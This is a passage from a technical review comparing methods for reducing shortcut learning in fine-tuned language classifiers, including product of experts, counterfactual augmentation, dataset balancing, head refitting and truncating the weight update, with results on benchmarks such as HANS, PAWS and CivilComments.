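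Nothing guarantees that the strongest direction is the unwanted one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the unwanted factor pulls the weights the same way in every example, that the task spreads over many directions, and that the unwanted pull is much the stronger. If it is *k* times as strong as the average pull of the task, and the task spreads evenly over *r* directions, the match between the direction found and the true one is at least

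1 − 2/(*k*√*r*),

ignoring sampling error. A perfect match is 1. With *k* = 5 and *r* = 16 the guarantee is 0.9, but with *k* = 1 and *r* = 4 it is zero, meaning no guarantee at all.

They argue that this is harmless, because the method then "correctly does not identify" a factor that isn't dominant. But the algorithm always finds and removes some strongest direction, and on a simple classification task, that direction could well represent the task itself. They recommend inspecting the vectors before deciding whether to remove them, which reintroduces human judgement into a method meant to work without labels. They don't fine-tune an encoder such as BERT as a classifier in any of their experiments.

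### What the corrections cost

The most common complaint about these methods is that they lower accuracy on ordinary test data. When Du and colleagues re-implemented a product of experts for comparison with LTGR, BERT's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.2% on MNLI and from 85.1% to 82.4% on FEVER. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because a model that ignores a cue that is right 90% of the time loses information about data from the same source. Its in-distribution score should fall unless the core feature makes up for it. Anyone who expects only data like the training set could keep the bias-only model and use the combined predictions. For everyone else, the lower score may be a better estimate of how well the model does the task.

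That defence doesn't apply to every drop in accuracy. A product of experts also weakens the training signal from good examples, so the main model may learn less about the task. The survey by Du and colleagues finds no consistent rule for when improving robustness reduces accuracy. Most methods that change the training lose some in-distribution accuracy, while better pretrained models tend to improve on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests.

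Tuning on the challenge set is a more serious problem for the published numbers. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they used test results to choose the penalty strength in their learned-mixin method. They had no validation data with a similar distribution shift, and they were following earlier work. Their other variants have no penalty strength to tune.

The inflation can be large because challenge-set scores vary widely between runs. With a standard deviation of 4 points, as in Ravuru and Srivastava's product of experts on HANS, the best of ten equally good runs will score on average about 6 points above the mean, which is about as large as LTGR's entire gain on HANS (5.9 points). Clark and colleagues suggest tuning on data with a related but different shift. It would also help to report results on a challenge set for a cue that nobody considered when designing the method.

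A fair comparison also needs a well-trained baseline. The ordinary BERT models in these trials score about 52% on HANS, but Tu and colleagues got 62.5% from BERT-base by training it for longer. That is nearly as high as the 63.8% Ravuru and Srivastava got with a product of experts. Longer training may therefore provide part of the correction's benefit, although the studies differ in other ways. According to the survey, corrected BERT-base models scored below 70% on HANS, while RoBERTa-base exceeded that with ordinary fine-tuning.

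A model can score better on a challenge set and still encode the cue. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, used probes to look for known biases in a model's vectors. They found that the more strongly a method pushed the model away from a bias, the easier that bias was to extract.

This is less surprising given that a model has to detect a cue to cancel it or to lower its confidence when the cue is present, as Clark and colleagues' main model did when it learned to use a token in reverse. Probing also does not show that the model's answers depend on the cue. The finding still matters to anyone who reuses the encoder, because a new head trained on data with the same spurious correlation could pick up the cue at least as easily as before. The survey reports a conjecture that the improvement in these models comes mainly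 from the classification head, and suggests correcting the head alone.

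## Adding counterexamples, retraining on balanced data and editing the trained model

Adding counterexamples to the training data is an alternative to correcting the loss so that the few already there count for more. McCoy and colleagues tried this with their challenge set, HANS, and Zhang and colleagues with theirs, PAWS. Tu and colleagues note that adding a small number of examples significantly improved scores on both sets.

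The number of counterexamples needed can be small. By McCoy and colleagues' counts for MNLI, adding about 1,900, or 0.5% of the training set, would stop complete word overlap from predicting the label. But someone has to know about the cue first, and the new examples usually come from templates. BERT learns the HANS templates almost immediately, so a high score after training on them may only mean that it recognises the templates.

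### Editing examples to change the label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, proposed having people edit existing examples just enough to change the correct label, then training on both versions. This method doesn't require anyone to name the cue. An editor might turn "A gripping film about Ohio with a superb cast" into "A dull film about Ohio with a wooden cast" (an invented example). "Ohio" and everything else the editor left unchanged then appear once with each label.

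In the two-weight model, the cue *a* is the same in both versions of an example while the label *y* changes sign, so *y*·*a* is +1 in one and −1 in the other. If every training example is paired this way, α is exactly one half and the first training step does not change the cue's weight.

Training on such data has had mixed results. Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace this to a lack of variety in the edits. The method treats any text the editors leave unchanged as irrelevant, even if it is good evidence for the label. If editors make a positive review negative by replacing its adjectives but overlook a closing line such as "I'd happily watch it again," that line occurs equally often with both labels, so training gives the model no reason to use it.

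Edits can also strengthen a cue. The easiest way to turn an entailment into a contradiction is to insert "not", and negation already predicts contradiction in MNLI. If 530 of 1,000 pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis are contradictions, and editors create another 500 contradictions by inserting "not", the share rises from 53% to 69%. Removing "not" to turn contradictions into entailments doesn't offset this, because the edited pairs no longer contain the cue.

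Ravuru and Srivastava cite this work as a reason for using GPT-4o's edited examples only to test models. Their comparison of remedies therefore doesn't measure how much training on counterfactual examples would help.

### Removing examples

Researchers can also balance a dataset by deleting some of the examples that support a cue. AFLite, which Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) studied in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, does this without requiring researchers to identify the cue first. It represents each example by a fixed vector from a pretrained model, then trains many linear classifiers on random parts of the data and tests each on the rest. It removes the examples that these classifiers most often label correctly, then repeats the procedure on the remaining examples.

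The filter relies on the assumption that a linear classifier succeeds mainly through shortcuts. Because a pretrained encoder's vectors also contain useful features, the filter will discard some examples that the classifier gets right by using those features. Swayamdipta and colleagues found with WinoGrande that training requires at least some of these examples. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* likewise reports poor results on MNLI, QQP and FEVER from training only on examples that a model had forgotten or never learned.

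Fazla and Hashemi try to separate the difficulty of the cue from the difficulty of the core feature before choosing what to keep. They first train a model to exaggerate the bias. After each epoch, they weight each example by e^(−loss/median loss), so an example with a tenth of the median loss gets a weight of 0.90 and one with five times the median gets 0.007. This concentrates training on examples where the model's loss is already low. They then train a second model as in a product of experts, using the first as the bias-only model.

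The method gives each example two scores, one from each model, by averaging its loss over the epochs. A high loss in the first model suggests that the example is a counterexample. The method selects these examples first, then uses the second score to fill the remaining places from the rest of the data. It then trains an ordinary model on the selection.

They tested this on four image datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the kind of bird in 95% of the training pictures. The table shows worst-group accuracy for different amounts of training data. The middle column shows what share of each selection would be counterexamples if it included all 240.

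| Data kept | Largest possible share of counterexamples | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 91.9% |
| 20% | 25% | 90.6% |
| 40% | 13% | 88.6% |
| 60% | 8% | 83.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 81.2% |

A 10% selection is exactly the size that could balance this dataset, and accuracy falls steadily as the selection grows, so balance probably accounts for most of the gain. A simpler selection, which used group labels to keep every counterexample and chose the rest at random, did about as well (92.7%). The method's contribution is finding the counterexamples without such labels, though average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. The final training run is no shorter, because Fazla and Hashemi use ten times as many epochs on a tenth of the data.

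They report no results on text, and MNLI would be harder to balance this way. A tenth of MNLI is about 39,000 pairs. Even if a selection of that size included all 727 non-entailment pairs with complete overlap that Tu and colleagues counted, those pairs would make up less than 2% of it.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) make a more general objection in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. If a dataset is balanced only for single words, combinations of words can still predict the label, as Feng and colleagues' code words did. There are too many combinations to balance, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, more than a hundred for every training example in MNLI. Balancing every combination would also leave a model nothing in the text to predict the label from. Balancing can also remove knowledge that a model ought to use, such as the fact that "amazing" is usually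 praise.

Balancing is therefore most useful for a few cues that someone has examined and judged irrelevant.

### Training on several datasets at once

Adding more varied data may help even if the data doesn't target a particular cue. Tu and colleagues tried this by training BERT on QQP and three entailment datasets together. The extra data can come from the same task as the main dataset, such as SNLI for MNLI, or from a related task, such as MNLI for QQP.

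Earlier studies had found that training a model on related tasks together does little for accuracy on ordinary test data. Tu and colleagues still expected a benefit because this kind of training can reduce the number of examples each task needs. That should matter most for counterexamples, since they are so scarce.

Tu and colleagues' removal experiment on QQP supports this, since most of the gain on PAWS depended on a few of QQP's own counterexamples. The extra datasets apparently helped BERT learn more from those few pairs but couldn't replace them. Tu and colleagues report no loss of in-distribution accuracy, so adding datasets is fairly safe to try when suitable ones exist. Still, BERT scored 45.9% on PAWS, below the roughly 69% that always answering "not a paraphrase" would score.

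### A second round of training on forgotten examples

*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* fine-tunes BERT on all the data for three epochs, then for three more at a lower learning rate on only the "forgettable" examples, a small part of the data. These are examples that a model either classified correctly and later got wrong, or never learned.

Models other than BERT can also identify forgettable examples. The researchers used a bi-LSTM and a bag-of-words model, which averages the word vectors in each sentence and ignores word order. After five epochs, the bag-of-words model was only 64.0% accurate on MNLI, and 63,390 of the training examples were forgettable for it, compared with 17,748 for BERT.

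These examples are much less biased than the full dataset. The table gives the average word overlap (the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the pair) and the share of hypotheses with a negation word or "any".

| MNLI training pairs | Overlap in entailments | Overlap in other pairs | Negation in contradictions | Negation in other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 | 0.22 | 31.5% | 10.4% |
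| Forgettable for BERT | 0.26 | 0.26 | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Forgettable for bag of words | 0.26 | 0.30 | 9.9% | 11.5% |

In the bag-of-words selection, both cues point slightly the wrong way. Nobody had to specify either cue to get this result.

The next table shows how a second round on different selections affected BERT.

| Examples in the second round | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 62.9% |
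| 63,390 random examples | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| Forgettable for BERT | 83.0% | 68.9% |
| Forgettable for bi-LSTM | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| Forgettable for bag of words | 83.1% | 70.5% |

The random selection controls for longer fine-tuning, which can raise BERT's score on HANS by itself. Random examples added less than a point here, so most of the 7.6-point gain came from the choice of examples. The researchers suggest that weaker models work better because they memorise less and produce a larger, more varied selection. However, the advantage over BERT's own forgettable examples is only about 1.6 points.

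On PAWS, the second round raised accuracy from 34.5% to 48.8%, while accuracy on QQP fell from 90.9% to 89.0%. The PAWS gain is harder to interpret, because a model that simply applied the overlap rule less consistently would also score closer to 50%.

Training on selected examples where a cue points to the wrong label could also teach the model to use that cue in reverse. This would lower its accuracy on the true entailments in HANS. The researchers report that their model lost less accuracy on these than the methods they compared it with, so reversal doesn't seem to explain the result. As with Just Train Twice, the second round may include mislabelled examples, and the researchers think noisy labels may account for some of the loss on QQP.

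### Refitting only the head

Deep feature reweighting also has a second round of training, but changes only the classification head. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced it in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). After ordinary fine-tuning, they freeze the encoder and fit a new head on data in which every combination of label and cue is equally common. If h(x) is the encoder's vector for an input, the new head's weights W minimise

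average of −log softmax(W h(x))ᵧ + a penalty on large weights,

where *y* is the correct label and the average is over the balanced data.

The two-weight model shows why this can work. Suppose the encoder supplies both the core feature and the cue. In the balanced data, the cue agrees with the label half the time, so its average push is β_s(2α − 1)/2 = 0. The new head's weight on the core feature grows, but its weight on the cue stays at zero even though the cue is still in the vector.

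The method assumes that the encoder has already learned the core feature during fine-tuning, in a form that a linear head can use. If the encoder's output vector contains only the cue, the new head can do no better than chance on the balanced data. It will also fail if the vector contains the two inputs of an XOR problem but not their combination.

Balancing discards a lot of data. Cutting each of the six groups in Sagawa and colleagues' MNLI training data to the size of the smallest would leave 9,126 examples, less than 5% of the total. Fitting a new head takes little data, though, because a head for three labels has only about 2,300 weights.

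The original method needs group labels, but Ravuru and Srivastava replace them with the code that detects each cue in UNMASK. For each cue that passed their editing test, they divide the training data by label and by whether the cue is present, take equally many examples from each group, and combine the selections for all the cues. (The combined set may no longer be balanced for every cue, since a selection balanced for one can be lopsided for another.)

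### Comparing the remedies

In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava compared several remedies on the same models and datasets. The table shows accuracy on HANS after training on MNLI, and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, averaged over three seeds. The weighted product of experts is an ordinary product of experts that also gives more weight to rare combinations of label and cue.

| Method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
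|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4% | 74.5% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Weighted product of experts | 65.0% | 78.6% | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| SCER | 59.6% | 75.3% | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 58.2% | 72.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Whole model refitted on balanced groups | 56.8% | 76.7% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Head refitted on balanced groups | no gain | no gain | 71.8% | 72.1% |

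The weighted product of experts raised BERT's score on HANS by 12.6 points and lowered its MNLI score by at most 1.2 points. Its lead over the unweighted version is too small to be very meaningful, because both had a standard deviation of more than 4 points. The model still made many errors on the pairs where overlap misleads. Its accuracy there rose from 9.5% to 55.5% for general word overlap, but only from 1.4% to 19.3% when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise.

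The ranking is nearly reversed on CivilComments. Refitting the head raised BERT's worst-group accuracy by almost 13 points, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. On MNLI, the same method lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points and did not improve its performance on HANS.

Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to where the cues are. In CivilComments, identity terms mostly push predictions towards one class, and the encoder already separates toxic from harmless comments well, so the head only has to reweight the existing features. In MNLI, the cues affect all three classes and involve relations between sentences, which a frozen head can't easily correct.

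This fits the method's central assumption. For RoBERTa on CivilComments, changing about 1,500 head weights added 16 points, so the fine-tuned encoder must already have held much of the information needed. HANS requires the encoder to compare the structures of two sentences. If word overlap was enough for most of the training data, fine-tuning may never have trained the encoder to represent the result of that comparison in a form the head can use. A product of experts can still change this because it also trains the encoder.

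The two tests also measure different things, and this probably favours head refitting on CivilComments. UNMASK's cues there included terms for six of the eight identities that define the test groups, whereas HANS consists of new sentences from templates. But the same reversal appears on groups within MNLI. For the six combinations of label and negation, refitting the head lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%, while the weighted product of experts raised it to 73.2%. (The hardest group has only 87 examples, so each one is worth more than a point.)

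Part of the gain on CivilComments may have little to do with identity terms. Ordinary BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, so its main problem there was missing toxic comments. Most comments in the dataset are harmless, but the refitting data has groups of equal size, so half of it is toxic. That should make the new head more likely to label any comment toxic.

Another experiment in the paper helps estimate the size of this effect. When Ravuru and Srivastava built the groups from ten insult words, with no identity terms, refitting the head still raised worst-group accuracy to 64.8%. This increase is nearly half of the full gain, although the results varied a lot between seeds. Refitting the head on data balanced only by label would be a useful check and would take little compute.

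A product of experts using the same insult list came within 2.5 points of the best result from refitting the head. Checking which cues BERT actually uses made little difference to the refitted head. Leaving out the one cue that failed the stricter editing test raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, a gain well within the variation between seeds.

How the head is fitted can matter more. The original recipe uses a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. With it, BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% for the three seeds, while RoBERTa's stayed near 87.4%. Ravuru and Srivastava used a gentler penalty for their main results. Anyone refitting a BERT head should therefore check ordinary accuracy over several seeds before looking at worst-group accuracy.

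### Cutting down the update after training

A remedy can also edit a finished model without further training. LEACE erases the directions for known cues from the model's vectors, but in Ravuru and Srivastava's comparison it lowered BERT's score on MNLI by about 15 points. In a 2026 workshop paper, Sun and Troitskii edit the weights instead, with a method that works even when the cue is unknown.

They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the update ΔW for each weight matrix, then break it into simple patterns with a singular value decomposition:

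ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each term responds to inputs along one direction, vᵢ, and adds to the output along another, uᵢ, with a strength given by the singular value σᵢ. Sun and Troitskii keep only the strongest terms and add their sum to the original weights. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, keeping 10% would leave 100 terms.

For example, suppose the update ΔW has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its singular values are 3 and 1, and keeping only the term with singular value 3 gives a matrix in which every entry is 1.5. The full update and the shortened one both map (1, 1) to (3, 3), but the full update maps (1, −1) to itself, while the shortened one maps it to (0, 0). The edit therefore preserves the update's effect on some inputs and removes it for others.

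Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned three text-generating models, with about 0.5, 1 and 7 billion weights, on CivilComments, MNLI, QQP and FEVER. They measured the gap between accuracy on examples that agree with a cue and accuracy on counterexamples. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, some setting reduced the gap by between 23% and 68% while costing less than two points of accuracy. The best settings kept 5% to 20% of the terms. (They also claim a reduction of up to five times on CivilComments, but a 68% reduction leaves about a third of the gap, so the factor is closer to three.)

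The edit needs no group labels, but choosing the best setting does, because that requires measuring the gap. The reported reductions are the best of several settings for each combination, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

They propose that fine-tuning stores broadly useful task patterns in the strongest terms and less consistent patterns, including shortcuts, in the weaker ones. Two controls offer some support. When they kept the weakest terms instead, accuracy collapsed faster than the gap shrank, and keeping a random selection gave results in between. LoRA, which limits the update to a few directions from the start, didn't reproduce the benefit either.

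But Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that this is still a hypothesis. They didn't examine what the individual terms respond to, and the singular values show no visible boundary between task and shortcut. Discarding terms also moves the model back towards its original weights, which could reduce the gap without separating the shortcut from the task. A good further control would be to multiply the whole update by a number below 1 and compare the gaps at equal accuracy.

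Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' GRASP relies on the opposite assumption, that the unwanted factor is the strongest direction in the update. Each assumption could hold in its own experiments, since a cue that appears in every example may produce a stronger direction than one with many exceptions. Shortcuts therefore can't be assumed in general to lie in either the strongest or the weakest directions of the update.

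Sun and Troitskii's own test with a planted cue fits this view. They put a marker at the start of every negative IMDB review in the training set and left the positive ones unmarked. In the test set, half of the reviews in each class had the marker. After fine-tuning, the model with 0.5 billion weights scored 51% overall. Its accuracy was 83 points higher on reviews that followed the training pattern than on those that broke it, which implies about 93% on the first group and 10% on the second. Before fine-tuning, it had scored 88% with almost no gap between the groups.

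Keeping 20% of the terms reduced the gap by only about a quarter. Keeping 5% raised accuracy to 87% and cut the gap to 4 points, but it also undid nearly all of the fine-tuning. Sun and Troitskii explain that the model could learn only the marker, so the update had no separate task patterns to preserve. This is slightly overstated, because the reviews still contained opinions the model could have learned from. But the marker made those opinions unnecessary, and the strongest terms, which the method removes last, probably encoded such a reliable cue.

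In this case, it would be simpler to skip fine-tuning and use the original model. This wouldn't work with BERT, which Sun and Troitskii didn't test, because its classification head has only random weights before fine-tuning.
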